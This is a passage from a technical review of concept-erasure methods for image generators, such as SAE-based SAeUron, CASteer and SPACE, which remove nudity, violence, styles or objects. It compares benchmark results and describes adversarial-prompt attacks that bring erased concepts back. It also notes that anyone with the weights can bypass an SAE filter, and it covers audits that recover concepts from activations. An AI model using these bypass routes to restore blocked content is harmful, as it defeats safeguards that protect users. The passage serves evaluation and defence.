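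Interpret then Deactivate (ItD) selects its features using the words "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". Its total of 18 detections equals SAeUron's, but 10 are of male genitalia, compared with 7 for the unmodified model. ItD removed nearly all other detections, including all 266 of female breasts. Perhaps the four words mostly activate features for female nudity, though so few detections could also be false alarms. Adding words for male nudity would be an easy way to check.

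### Concept Steerers and the choice of measure

Kim and Ghadiyaram count pictures containing nudity instead of body parts, and use a lower NudeNet threshold of 0.45. By this measure, 17.8% of the unmodified model's pictures (about 837) contain nudity. Concept Steerers reduces this to 0.36% (about 17 pictures), but this count cannot be compared with SAeUron's 18 body parts.

The test favours Concept Steerers somewhat, because its SAE was trained on the same I2P prompts. Kim and Ghadiyaram also compared text-encoder layers, SAE sizes and steering strengths on these prompts. Changing the SAE size alone varied the result from 0.36% to 0.53%, a difference of about eight pictures. Concept Steerers beat the best competing method, TraSCE, which steers the denoising process away from the concept, by only about four pictures.

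An ordinary negative prompt, which tells the generator what to avoid, lowers the share to 0.74%, or about 35 pictures, without an SAE. Concept Steerers has a slightly better CLIPScore on COCO captions, at 30.8 compared with 30.1. For prompts that aren't designed to force nudity, the SAE is therefore a modest improvement on a much simpler method.

Results for UCE, the closed-form eraser, show how much depends on the set-up:

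| Study | Measure | Unmodified model | UCE | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Ghadiyaram | Pictures with nudity | 17.8% | 0.87% | 5% |
| Cywiński and Deja | Exposed body parts | 743 | 182 | 24% |
| *Empty SPACE* | Nudity generation rate | 66.9% | 39.4% | 59% |

The tests use different model versions and detector settings, and possibly different selections of prompts and settings for UCE. The ranking of the methods can also change. UCE does better than MACE in Kim and Ghadiyaram's test but worse in Cywiński and Deja's.

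### What a low count means

In *Look But Don't Touch*, Cassano and colleagues report an artefact rate of 98% for SAEmnesia's pictures when it suppresses the single nudity feature. NudeNet is unlikely to detect a body in a nearly blank picture or a faint silhouette. We can therefore infer very little from SAEmnesia's 47 detections about whether it can turn a nude into a clothed person.

If the 98% applies to all 4,703 pictures, only about 94 had no visible damage. Most of the damaged pictures probably had no nudity to remove, since Kim and Ghadiyaram found nudity in fewer than a fifth of the original model's pictures.

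SAEmnesia's scores on COCO captions show no such damage. Its FID of 14.72 is close to the original model's 14.04, which would be surprising if it ruined many pictures of ordinary people. The nudity feature may respond to something common in I2P but rare in COCO, such as painted portraits. The COCO scores may also not reflect the settings used on I2P. The scores are identical for one feature at $-49$ and two at $-600$, which is unlikely for two separate measurements unless neither edit affects COCO pictures. Using the I2P settings to generate COCO pictures of people and measuring the artefacts would help explain the discrepancy.

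Patch replacement gives cleaner pictures. It lowered SAEmnesia's artefact rate from 98% to 39.7%, and its detections from 47 to 27. With two features, detections fell from 9 to 7. For SAeUron they rose slightly, from 18 to 21, but the artefact rate improved there too. Strong suppression is therefore not necessary for a low count. (The study reuses each original method's CLIPScore and FID for the version with replacement, so these scores cannot show whether replacement affects ordinary pictures.)

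Even an artefact rate of 39.7% is more than twice the share of pictures in which the original model produced nudity, so every picture that lost its nudity could be among those with artefacts. That is unlikely, and Cassano and colleagues show examples of cleaner removal, but the two averages don't rule it out.

A better test would use only the prompts for which the original model produces nudity. Suppose there are 800 of them, and after removal the detector finds nudity in 10 pictures, but 600 are ruined. Counting detections alone gives a success rate of almost 99%, although at most 200 pictures, or a quarter, are usable. If the prompt asks for a portrait, a usable picture should also still show a person. Kim and Ghadiyaram's user study cannot show how often Concept Steerers produces usable pictures from such prompts, because it used only harmless pictures.

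### Hate, harassment and violence

I2P also covers harms that have no fixed appearance. Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on these harms with Q16, a classifier that labels pictures as appropriate or inappropriate. The table gives the percentage of pictures Q16 labeled inappropriate and includes Receler, an eraser that adds small trained modules to the denoiser.

| Category | Unmodified model | SAeUron | Receler |
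|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 44.2 | 45.4 | 28.6 |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 40.7 | 21.7 |
| Violence | 46.3 | 46.9 | 27.1 |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 41.6 | 24.8 |
| Shocking content | 59.5 | 53.9 | 34.8 |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 36.3 | 21.3 |
| Overall | 46.9 | 44.6 | 26.4 |

SAeUron lowers the overall rate by only 2.3 percentage points, and its rates for hate, harassment and violence are slightly higher than with no removal. Older erasers do much better, with 31.1% for ESD-x and 33.5% for UCE. SAeUron's edits still affected ordinary images. CLIPScore on COCO captions fell to 30.45 and FID rose to 15.08, both worse than after removing nudity. SAeUron seems to have suppressed features that ordinary pictures use, but not those responsible for the harm.

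Cywiński and Deja attribute the failure to the features the SAE learns from the denoiser, which stand for visible things such as a cat's ears or whiskers. The method can therefore remove nudity or blood, which have a recognisable appearance, but not an abstract notion such as hate. In a picture of a man shouting at a colleague, for example, the man, the open mouth and the desk could all appear in a harmless picture, so none of their features would identify harassment.

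The way SAeUron selects features makes this worse. The score averages a feature's share of the activation over all pictures of a category. If a blood feature has a share of 0.015 in pictures with blood, but only one violent picture in ten contains blood, its average share is 0.0015. A feature for something more common in violent pictures, such as men or dark backgrounds, could then score higher.

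The results by category only partly support this explanation. Results for self-harm and shocking content, where blood and wounds are likely, improved by about six points each. But results for violence did not improve at all, even though violent images should often include blood or weapons too. The training data might be another reason. Cywiński and Deja don't say which prompts they used to train the SAE or select features for this test. If they used COCO captions again, the SAE would have been trained on little violence.

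Concept Steerers had more success with violence, using the concept prompt "violence, blood". Kim and Ghadiyaram tested it on 750 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a method for writing prompts that get past erasers. With the SAE on the text encoder's tenth layer, Q16 still flagged 43.73% of the pictures. With the SAE on the eighth layer, it flagged 83.86%, although that layer worked almost as well as the tenth for nudity. Violence may become easy to separate only later in the text encoder, which would fit the idea that it is more abstract than nudity. However, the examples of successful removal still depend on removing visible details, namely blood and firearms.

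One way to test Cywiński and Deja's explanation would be to train an SAE on pictures that include all these harms, then sort the violent pictures by whether they show blood, wounds or weapons. If the explanation is right, removal should work for pictures with such details and fail for the others. If removal works for both, the original SAE probably lacked suitable training data.

A second test could show where the method fails. Researchers could train two simple classifiers to distinguish hateful pictures from similar harmless ones, one using the block's raw activations and the other using the SAE features. If both fail, the block probably lacks the information in a usable form. If only the classifier on the SAE features fails, the SAE has lost the information. If both succeed, the features do carry information about hate, and the problem is in how SAeUron selects or suppresses them.

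## How selective the removal is, compared with fine-tuning

A selective eraser removes its target and leaves everything else unchanged. In the widest comparison, on the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, SAeUron is better than nine other erasers at removing styles, but SalUn, a fine-tuning eraser, is better at removing objects.

### Styles and objects on UnlearnCanvas

Cywiński and Deja took the scores of the other nine erasers from the original benchmark. The tables below show five of them, including EDiff, another fine-tuning eraser, and SPM, which adds small modules to the denoiser. These are the results for styles, in per cent:

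| Method | UA | IRA | CRA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.58 | 80.97 | 93.96 | 91.2 |
| UCE | 98.40 | 60.22 | 47.71 | 68.8 |
| SalUn | 86.26 | 90.39 | 95.08 | 90.6 |
| EDiff | 92.42 | 73.91 | 98.93 | 88.4 |
| SPM | 60.94 | 92.39 | 84.33 | 79.2 |
| SAeUron | 95.80 | 99.10 | 99.40 | 98.1 |

ESD and UCE remove the target concept slightly more effectively than SAeUron, but they damage other concepts much more. After ESD removes one style, about one in five pictures in the other styles loses its style too, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for SAeUron.

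The results for objects look quite different:

| Method | UA | IRA | CRA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.15 | 55.78 | 44.23 | 64.1 |
| UCE | 94.31 | 39.35 | 34.67 | 56.1 |
| SalUn | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 94.3 |
| EDiff | 86.67 | 94.03 | 48.48 | 76.4 |
| SPM | 71.25 | 90.79 | 81.65 | 81.2 |
| SAeUron | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 90.0 |

SalUn leaves the removed object recognisable in 13% of pictures, compared with 21% for SAeUron. The two retain other objects about equally well, but the style becomes unrecognisable in 4.4% of SAeUron's pictures and 0.4% of SalUn's.

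Both methods had some advantages on this benchmark. SalUn also trains on the data it should retain, presumably images of the same concepts the benchmark uses to test retention. Cywiński and Deja trained SAeUron's SAE on the same objects and styles, and tuned the method's settings for each object. ESD may handle objects better than its score suggests, because the benchmark includes only the ESD-x variant.

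Two newer SAE methods have caught up with SalUn. SAEParate averages 95.1% for objects, and G-SAE with patch replacement averages 95.3%. But these averages do not measure visible damage, and Cassano and colleagues list artefact rates only for SAE methods, so it is unclear which method produces the most usable pictures.

### Why the published figures for SAeUron differ

The scores above come from the version of the SAeUron paper published at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The first preprint reported object scores of 84.23% for UA, 90.05% for IRA and 76.78% for CRA. The later version reports less object removal but much better retention. The style scores changed by at most 1.3 points.

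The settings changed between the versions, but that wouldn't explain these results. In the preprint, SAeUron suppressed an average of 1.9 features per object, with an average multiplier of about −12. In the ICML version, it suppressed about 15, with an average multiplier of −21.5. Suppressing more features more strongly should remove more and do more damage, but the opposite happened.

The real difference may be the choice of features. The ICML version discards features that activate more often than 99% of the others, a step missing from the preprint's description of the method. Features active in most pictures have high mean activations, and SAeUron's formula multiplies by the mean, so suppressing them could cause a lot of damage even at a weak multiplier. This would fit the settings for waterfalls, which went from a few features at −1 to 30 features at −30. The preprint also tuned each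 object for the average of UA and IRA, so the tuning did not protect styles.

The 2026 rerun by Cassano and colleagues got a UA of 87.16%, an IRA of 85.57% and a CRA of 74.14%, which are much closer to the preprint's results than to those in the ICML version. The released code or settings may still have matched the earlier version, but this is a guess.

The ICML figures seem the better basis for comparison, because the SAEParate study came close to them with a newly trained SAE. SalUn's average on objects is higher than SAeUron's either way, by 4.3 points using the ICML result and 12 points using the rerun.

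### What the averages hide

Cywiński and Deja also report how often the classifier recognises each of the 20 objects after the removal of each one. Some of the results are striking:

| Removed object | Still recognised | Other objects most affected | IRA for this removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.6% | Dogs 0.0%, rabbits 3.0% | 87.5% |
| Dogs | 0.0% | Cats 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Rabbits | 0.2% | Cats 0.0%, fishes 12.6%, frogs 51.0% | 85.4% |
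| Fishes | 2.6% | Rabbits 4.6%, frogs 10.6% | 88.0% |
| Frogs | 0.0% | Fishes 48.8%, rabbits 54.6% | 92.8% |
| Towers | 50.0% | Humans 71.8% | 96.3% |
| Human | 91.4% | Statues 88.6% | 98.6% |

Removing cats eliminates dogs completely and rabbits almost completely. IRA for this removal is still 87.5%, because it averages over the 19 other objects, and losing one entirely lowers it by only 5.3 points. The published IRA also averages over all 20 removals, so it covers $20 \times 19 = 380$ pairs of a removed and a retained object, and a total loss in one pair lowers it by only 0.26 points.

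Serious damage occurs in only ten of the 380 pairs, all among the five animals at the top of the table. The classifier recognises the retained animal in 0% to 55% of pictures for these pairs, and the retained object in at least 71.8% for every other pair. Without the ten pairs, IRA would be 97.5% instead of 95.47%. SalUn's IRA is 0.88 points higher than SAeUron's. Recognition falling from 100% to 0% in three or four pairs would make the same difference, so this small lead is weak evidence of how each method treats similar objects.

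A high IRA can also mean that the removal had little effect, since a removal that barely affects its target will probably leave other objects alone too. SAeUron removes humans, statues and trees least successfully, and these three removals have the highest IRAs.

The 20 objects fall into three groups:

- **Selective removal.** For eight objects, including birds, jellyfish and sandwiches, the classifier recognises the target in fewer than 15% of pictures and every other object in at least 74%.
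- **Removal that takes other animals with it.** This happens with cats, dogs, rabbits, fishes and frogs.
- **Incomplete removal.** The other seven objects remain recognisable in 22% to 91% of pictures.

Someone who wants to remove a single object therefore learns more from that object's row than from the averages.

### Why removing cats also removes dogs

Cywiński and Deja attribute the harm that removing cats does to images of dogs mainly to a head feature, which SAeUron selects for both animals in the first 10 of the 100 timesteps. SAeUron suppresses only one feature per timestep to remove cats, so during those ten steps the whole edit acts on a feature that is also needed to generate dogs.

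Ten steps may be enough because they come at the start, when the picture's layout forms. If no head forms then, the later steps have little to develop into one, even though the selected features no longer overlap.

One could test this by starting the suppression at the eleventh step, or by using the best feature that the two animals don't share. A more general remedy would be to change the score. Because it averages a feature's share over the other objects, it hardly penalises a feature that is as active on one of them as on the target. If it used the highest share on any single other object instead, such a feature would score about zero.

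The shared head feature does not explain the whole pattern. Removing rabbits eliminates cats but leaves dogs recognisable in 99.2% of pictures, and removing dogs leaves rabbits recognisable in 92.8%. Removing either fishes or rabbits severely damages pictures of the other, although the two don't look much alike. They may share an early feature for something coarser, such as a rounded body in the middle of the picture.

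Lei and Yao found similar sharing in SharedSAE, their single SAE for four blocks of SDXL. Feature 6223 is among the ten selected for cats, for dogs and for horses, and its activation follows the animal's body whatever the species. Its average activation is 10 to 100 times lower on other concepts. Suppression can also introduce a related concept. When Lei and Yao removed a horse or a motorcycle, a person sometimes appeared in the same place, with roughly the same outline.

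Erasing a concept by changing the model's weights can damage similar concepts too. Cywiński and Deja note that the original UnlearnCanvas study found this problem with the other methods. The problem is easier to diagnose with an SAE, because researchers can look up which features two concepts share and see where in the picture those features are active.

### Removing several concepts

A company that offers an image generator may receive removal requests one after another. To simulate this, Cywiński and Deja removed six styles in sequence: Abstractionism, Byzantine, Cartoon, Cold Warm, Ukiyoe and Van Gogh. After each removal, they measured UA over all the styles removed so far and averaged IRA and CRA to measure retention. SAeUron kept a high UA and retained far more than the other erasers, whose retention dropped as the requests accumulated.

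This is expected, given how the methods work. With SAeUron, each new request adds one feature per timestep to the list to suppress and leaves the earlier edits unchanged. A fine-tuning method has to train a model that earlier removals have already changed, so damage can build up, and the new training can partly undo an earlier removal.

Cywiński and Deja then removed 49 of the 50 styles at once. Each style needs one feature, so this takes at most 49 of the SAE's features per timestep, or 0.24%. They conclude that a single SAE can remove many concepts together. However, IRA in this test depends entirely on the one style left to retain.

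Removing several objects at once is much harder, and in the SAEParate study SAeUron retained almost nothing after removing five. This is partly because objects need more features and stronger multipliers than styles, and partly because each removal can damage other objects. If the effects in the table are additive, removing cats and fishes would also eliminate most dogs, rabbits and frogs.

### SPACE: making the edited weights sparse

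The weight-changing erasers in the UnlearnCanvas comparison date from 2023 and 2024. SPACE, a closed-form eraser from 2026, uses sparsity differently from sparse autoencoders. It edits cross-attention weights, as UCE does, but sets most of them to zero.

*Empty SPACE* introduces the method because UCE works poorly on SDXL. The key and value matrices of cross-attention have 340 million weights in SDXL, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5. UCE spreads tiny changes over all of them. SPACE adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights to UCE's loss $L(W)$:

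$$\min_W\; L(W) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|$$

No single formula gives the minimum, so SPACE approaches it in up to 1,000 steps. Each step moves the weights a little way down the gradient of $L$ and then shrinks every weight towards zero by a fixed amount $a$:

$$w \leftarrow \text{sign}(w)\,\max(|w| - a,\ 0)$$

With $a = 0.02$, a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.03 and a weight of 0.01 becomes 0. Weights that matter to $L$ recover in the next gradient step, while the others stay at zero. In the end, 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights are zero. The whole edit takes less than two minutes.

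The method seems to work because of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, the same procedure left Van Gogh's style about as visible as UCE did. Increasing UCE's erasure strength made the pictures stop matching their prompts and still didn't cleanly remove the style.

The evidence for selectivity is weaker. In one test on SDXL, the target was Van Gogh, and CLIP identified the style of each picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which it recognised the style named in the prompt, and includes Concept Ablation, an older fine-tuning eraser:

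| Method | Van Gogh (removed) | Monet | Picasso | Hokusai | Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| UCE | 86 | 94 | 98 | 100 | 96 |
| Concept Ablation | 76 | 88 | 82 | 100 | 92 |
| SPACE | 72 | 88 | 58 | 100 | 74 |

*Empty SPACE* reports that its own method, SPACE, best balances removal and preservation, but here SPACE damaged Picasso's style more than Van Gogh's. Concept Ablation removed nearly as much and preserved more. SPACE did better when it targeted Van Gogh and Monet together, with Picasso's style still recognisable in 92% of pictures.

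Stronger sparsity also changes the pictures produced from harmless prompts more. On Juggernaut-XL, a customised version of SDXL, a low $\lambda$ reduced the number of pictures with nudity from 78 to 48, and a higher one reduced it to 19. Over the same range, the kernel inception distance between the edited and original models' pictures on harmless prompts rose from 0.004 to 0.011.

*Empty SPACE* does not test any SAE method, but Lei and Yao compare SharedSAE with its published results. They used the 142 I2P prompts that concern nudity and counted the SDXL pictures in which NudeNet detected an exposed body part:

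| Method | Pictures with a detection |
|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 59 |
| UCE | 37 |
| SPACE | 16 |
| SharedSAE | 1 |

SharedSAE clearly leads on removal, and its one remaining detection was a bare foot. However, the comparison counts only detections. It does not measure how many pictures are still usable or what happens to harmless ones, so it cannot show which method is more selective.

There is no direct comparison for styles. SharedSAE usually weakened them without removing them, and SPACE left Van Gogh's style recognisable in 72% of pictures, so neither method convincingly removes a single style on SDXL.

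### CASteer: steering without an autoencoder

An SAE needs hours of training before it can remove anything. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu et al., 2025) skips this training and computes a direction for the target concept from pairs of prompts, such as "a girl on a beach, nudity" and "a girl on a beach". It generates an image from each prompt, starting from the same noise, then averages the outputs of each cross-attention layer over all patches and subtracts one image's average from the other's. The difference, averaged over many pairs and scaled to length 1, is the steering vector $s$ for that layer and timestep. *CASteer* uses 210 pairs for nudity and 50 for Snoopy, the cartoon dog.

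During generation, CASteer changes the output $c$ of every cross-attention layer at every patch:

$$c' = c - \beta\,\max(s \cdot c,\ 0)\,s, \qquad \beta = 2$$

The product $s \cdot c$ measures how much of the concept is present in a patch, and CASteer leaves the patch unchanged if this value is negative. If $s = (1,\ 0)$ and $c = (3,\ 4)$, then $s \cdot c = 3$ and $c' = (-3,\ 4)$. The concept's part of the vector changes sign, as it would with a multiplier of −1 on a single SAE feature, but the vector's length is still 5, whereas SAeUron's strong edits can make a vector much longer. CASteer may need only a mild edit because it edits every layer through which the prompt enters the denoiser, while SAeUron edits one block.

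Gaintseva and colleagues compare CASteer with SAeUron on removing nudity, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the I2P prompts. Their scores for SAeUron match those in the SAeUron paper.

| Method | All detections | Breasts (female), buttocks, genitalia | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 18 | 8 | 30.89 | 14.37 |
| CASteer, editing every patch | 12 | 9 | 30.69 | 13.28 |
| CASteer, editing only patches with $s \cdot c > 0$ | 7 | 7 | 31.09 | 13.02 |

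CASteer's lead in the total comes almost entirely from feet, bellies and armpits. For the body parts that matter most, the methods are nearly equal. CASteer has the better FID, but both of its values are below the unmodified model's 14.04, and removing nudity can lower FID on COCO for reasons unrelated to image quality.

The difference is much larger for the other harms in I2P, which SAeUron hardly reduced. With CASteer, the Q16 classifier flagged 27.8% of the pictures in the violence category and 29.0% in the hate category, compared with 46.9% and 45.4% for SAeUron. These figures come from separate papers, but both list the same results for the unmodified model and for Receler in these categories. Cross-attention outputs therefore contain information that helps reduce such harms. SAeUron may have failed more because of its choice of block, training data or features than because hate and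 violence are abstract.

CASteer is less impressive at leaving similar concepts alone. When it removed Snoopy, the pictures of other characters changed considerably. The table compares it with DoCo, a fine-tuning eraser that removed Snoopy about equally well by CLIPScore. It gives the FID between each method's pictures and those of the original model, so lower is better:

| Method | Mickey | SpongeBob | Dog | Legislator |
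|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoCo | 31.1 | 21.6 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| CASteer | 89.6 | 81.4 | 31.8 | 37.1 |

The prompt pairs may be part of the reason. For Snoopy, they have the form "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird). The difference between the two prompts contains everything Snoopy adds to the picture, including the cartoon look he shares with Mickey. Naming a similar character in the second prompt, as in "junco, with Mickey", would cancel much of what the two characters have in common. The same could be tried for cats, with dogs in the second prompt.

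## How well the removal withstands attempts to bring the concept back

Most of the results so far come from prompts that were not written to defeat concept removal. In an adversarial-prompt test, a program searches for wording that makes the edited model produce the removed concept. Researchers have tested SAeUron, SAEmnesia and PEAK with the same program, UnlearnDiffAtk. SAeUron resists it very well for nudity and styles. Its score drops sharply for objects, but its developers dispute what the drop means.

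### Nudity and styles

Cywiński and Deja used 143 prompts that all produce nudity in unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which each edited model still produced nudity, before and after UnlearnDiffAtk altered them:

| Method | Original prompts | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| EDiff | 0.00 | 2.11 |
| SalUn | 1.41 | 11.27 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.75 | 21.13 |
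| MACE | 9.10 | 74.57 |
| ESD | 20.42 | 76.05 |
| UCE | 21.83 | 79.58 |

Two prompts succeeded against SAeUron, and EDiff's rate corresponds to three, so these methods are practically tied. The test is useful because it can reveal failures that the original prompts miss. MACE produced nudity for only 9% of the original prompts but for three quarters of the altered ones.

Cywiński and Deja think the weaker methods mostly mask a concept, while SAeUron filters the activations that produce it. An altered prompt can avoid every word for nudity, but the denoiser still has to generate the naked body, and SAeUron's features can respond when it does. SAeUron also suppresses so many features for nudity that an attack is unlikely to keep all of them inactive.

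The study does not report how many of the attacked pictures still show a person, so ruined pictures may account for part of the low rate.

SAeUron's unlearning accuracy (UA) for styles dropped only slightly under attack, while that of several other erasers dropped sharply. Styles depend more on a single block of the denoiser than objects do, so there are fewer other parts through which an attack can restore a removed style.

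### The dispute over objects

SAeUron's UA for objects fell sharply in Cywiński and Deja's own test. Cassano and colleagues found the same in 2026, when they attacked SAeUron and SAEmnesia with and without patch replacement:

| Method | UA before the attack | UA after the attack | Drop as a share of the starting UA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 83.7% | 34.2% | 59% |
| SAeUron with replacement | 84.6% | 28.3% | 67% |
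| SAEmnesia | 97.6% | 57.5% | 41% |
| SAEmnesia with replacement | 91.1% | 56.2% | 38% |

After the attack, the classifier recognised the removed object in about two thirds of SAeUron's pictures and in more than two fifths of SAEmnesia's.

Patch replacement doesn't make removal more robust. For SAEmnesia, it shrinks the drop in UA under attack from 40.1 to 34.9 points, which Cassano and colleagues count as an improvement, but UA starts lower with replacement and ends slightly lower. For SAeUron, replacement makes the result worse. Widening the mask by two patches instead of one changes UA after the attack by less than two points for either SAE.

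Cywiński and Deja argue that most of the successful attacks on objects did not bring the object back. The classifier assigns one of 20 object labels to every picture, so if SAeUron removes a statue and nothing takes its place, the label is close to a guess. The attack checks the label after each change to the prompt and needs only one match, so it can succeed by luck.

Luck could explain much of the result, because a classifier that picked at random among 20 objects would pick the target at least once in ten tries 40% of the time. A real classifier's picks are neither evenly spread nor independent, so the actual rate of chance matches could be higher or lower.

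The evidence for this explanation consists of example pictures and CLIPScores. In the examples, which cover architecture, flames, trees and statues, the object is still missing after the attack. The average CLIPScore between a picture and the name of the removed object was 0.2329 before the attack and 0.2403 after a successful one.

The rise is small, but it is hard to say how small because the study gives no score for pictures that do show the object. If such pictures scored 0.28, the rise could mean that about one in six successful attacks restored the object and the others changed nothing. The score is also an average over many objects, so a few of them could return often without raising it much. The scores therefore support the claim that recovery is uncommon, but a fair number of attacks may still have restored the object.

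The 2026 results raise some doubt that guessing is the whole explanation. SAEmnesia faces the same problem with the classifier, yet it lost a smaller share of its removals than SAeUron. Damaged pictures also can't be the main source of labels that are correct by chance, because patch replacement damages far fewer pictures and SAeUron did no better with it. Neither point is decisive, since a clean picture of an empty background also leaves the classifier guessing, and the two SAEs may leave different things behind when they remove an object.

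A few simple checks could show whether the successful prompts restore the concept or only get the right label by chance. Researchers could rerun those prompts from new starting noise. A prompt that restores dogs should keep producing them, while a chance label should usually disappear. They could also alter the prompts at random, with as many tries as the attack gets, to measure how often the label matches by chance. Finally, people or a classifier with a "none of these" option could check the images.

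### Text-encoder methods and PEAK

Tian and colleagues report that Interpret then Deactivate (ItD) also withstands adversarial prompts. Jiang and colleagues are sceptical of text-encoder methods in general. They argue that these methods only break the link between words and a concept, so the denoiser can still draw the concept and an unusual prompt can bring it back.

Their results partly contradict this, because AdvUnlearn works in the text encoder and was among the most robust erasers they tested. But AdvUnlearn, unlike the SAE methods, trains on adversarial prompts. ItD's gate could also let an altered prompt through without removing the concept. Concept Steerers has no gate, but it needed a stronger setting for such prompts.

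Jiang and colleagues tested PEAK's removal of nudity against three attacks. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion generate prompts without access to the edited model, while UnlearnDiffAtk uses the model's internals. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the CLIPScore on ordinary COCO captions. STEREO is an eraser designed to resist such attacks.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIPScore |
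|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 94.74 | 96.50 | 98.31 | 26.63 |
| PEAK | 0.00 | 0.80 | 16.10 | 26.46 |
| STEREO | 1.40 | 1.10 | 15.25 | 25.16 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.70 | 0.30 | 16.95 | 23.96 |
| MACE | 1.75 | 1.40 | 73.73 | 24.04 |
| ESD | 40.70 | 6.70 | 83.05 | 25.64 |

PEAK is about as robust as the two best alternatives, STEREO and AdvUnlearn. The rates for UnlearnDiffAtk are consistent with a set of 118 prompts, and if that is the number used, PEAK differs from each alternative by one prompt. Its main advantage is that ordinary pictures match their captions almost as well as before the removal.

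The comparison includes no other SAE method. SAeUron's 1.40% looks much better than PEAK's 16.10%, but the two were tested on different prompts. AdvUnlearn scored 21.13% in the SAeUron study and 16.95% in the PEAK study, so the tests were probably about equally hard. SAeUron may well be harder than PEAK to defeat with prompts alone.

### Prompts alone, or access to the weights

The value of this robustness depends on what an attacker can do. A user of an online image service can only write prompts, but someone who has downloaded the model's weights can also change how it runs.

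SAeUron offers no protection against someone who has the model's weights, because they can leave out the SAE and the unchanged generator will produce the concept as before. Cywiński and Deja acknowledge this and recommend the method only where users have no direct access to the model. The same limit applies to SAEmnesia, patch replacement, ItD and Concept Steerers.

PEAK leaves no SAE for a user to switch off, but this helps only if the developer edits the model before releasing it. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 is already public, so anyone who wants its full abilities can download it.

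UnlearnDiffAtk is an odd test for an SAE that runs during generation, because it needs access that users of an online service don't have, and anyone with that access could remove the SAE instead. A low success rate is still reassuring for an online service, because its users have less access than the attack needs. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are closer to what those users could try, but Cywiński and Deja report results only for UnlearnDiffAtk.

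The attack is also general, and neither Cywiński and Deja nor Cassano and colleagues describe adapting it to the SAE. An attack tailored to the SAE would search for prompts that produce a recognisable concept without activating the features selected for it. Such prompts may exist, since features in SDXL Turbo were often inactive where one would expect them to be active. SAeUron's success against a general attack is encouraging, but a tailored attack could be more effective, and a company that relies on the method should run one itself.

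### Using SAEs to audit erased models

Erasers that change the weights can also hide a concept without fully removing it. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues used SAEs to check for this in six erasers on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE and MACE, with 13 concepts. They tried to restore each concept by changing activations, without changing the prompt or the weights. None of the six erasers itself uses an SAE.

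The SAEs learn only from the original model, so their features describe how that model worked before the edit. Shi and colleagues then run both models on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog on the same pavement. Let $\mu_{N,i}$ be the average difference in the activation of feature $i$ between the two prompts in the original model, $s_i$ the standard deviation of that difference, and $\mu_{E,i}$ the average difference in the erased model. The score of the feature is

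$$V_i = \frac{|\mu_{N,i}|}{s_i}\,(1 - R_i), \qquad R_i = \frac{\mu_{E,i}}{\mu_{N,i}} \ \text{ limited to between 0 and 1}$$

A high score means that the feature reliably distinguished cats from dogs and that the eraser weakened this response. Suppose a feature has $\mu_{N,i} = 4$ and $s_i = 2$. If erasure shrinks the difference from 4 to 0.4, then $R_i = 0.1$ and the score is 1.8. If the difference shrinks only to 3.6, the score is 0.2.

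The audit takes the ten highest-scoring features in each of three blocks and adds their decoder directions to the erased model's activations, in proportion to the differences $\mu_{N,i}$ from the original model. It adds the same amounts for every prompt and tests the result on a kind of scene not used to choose the features.

As a control, Shi and colleagues give the same values to an equal number of random features. They count a concept as recovered only if the detector finds it significantly more often, and at least 20 percentage points more often, than with the random features. Another control uses features that still respond after the erasure.

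Of the 78 combinations of concept and eraser, 67 went through the full audit. The other 11 left too few usable test cases, mostly because the eraser had not removed the concept in the first place. These are some of the results, as the percentage of test pictures in which a detector found the concept:

| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
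| Cat | 100 | 74 | 10 | 76 |
| Nudity | 91 | 71 | 48 | 59 |
| Spider-Man | 100 | 24 | 4 | 55 |
| Van Gogh | 68 | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Monet | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random features reached at most 6% in these cases. Across the whole audit, Shi and colleagues recovered the concept in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos. These 40 recoveries count the better result from two ways of choosing the blocks. Using only one way throughout gives 22 or 37, depending on which is used.

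The choice of features affects how often the concept returns. In the version of the audit that tested surviving features, those features restored the concept in 4% of pictures on average, compared with 22% for weakened features and 2% for random ones.

Shi and colleagues call their main results exploratory because they had already seen some of the test results when they made later choices. When they repeated the cat test for UCE on new scenes, with all choices fixed in advance, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, and in none with random features. This was below their threshold for recovery, although the detector found a cat in only 21 of the original model's 48 pictures. A small test on the newer generator FLUX.1-schnell found the target, an English springer, in 11 of 48 pictures, against 8 with random features.

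Detectors can also count fragments as recovered concepts. Many of the restored bicycles are repeated frames that fill the picture and leave no room for the rider the prompt asked for. For the painter Seurat, the recovery rate after removal with ESD-x was 94%, but it fell to 19% when the classifier could also choose "a pointillist painting". Human judgments of cats were more favourable. Three raters recognised a cat in 12 of 20 pictures with the selected features and in 2 of 20 with random ones.

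When cat directions were added to a model edited with ESD-x, a detector found cats in 29 of 40 pictures generated from prompts for dogs, compared with 3 for random features. The added directions come from the original model and bring information with them, so such tests do not establish that the erased models still contain the concepts of cats and bicycles. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much of the concept remains after erasure.

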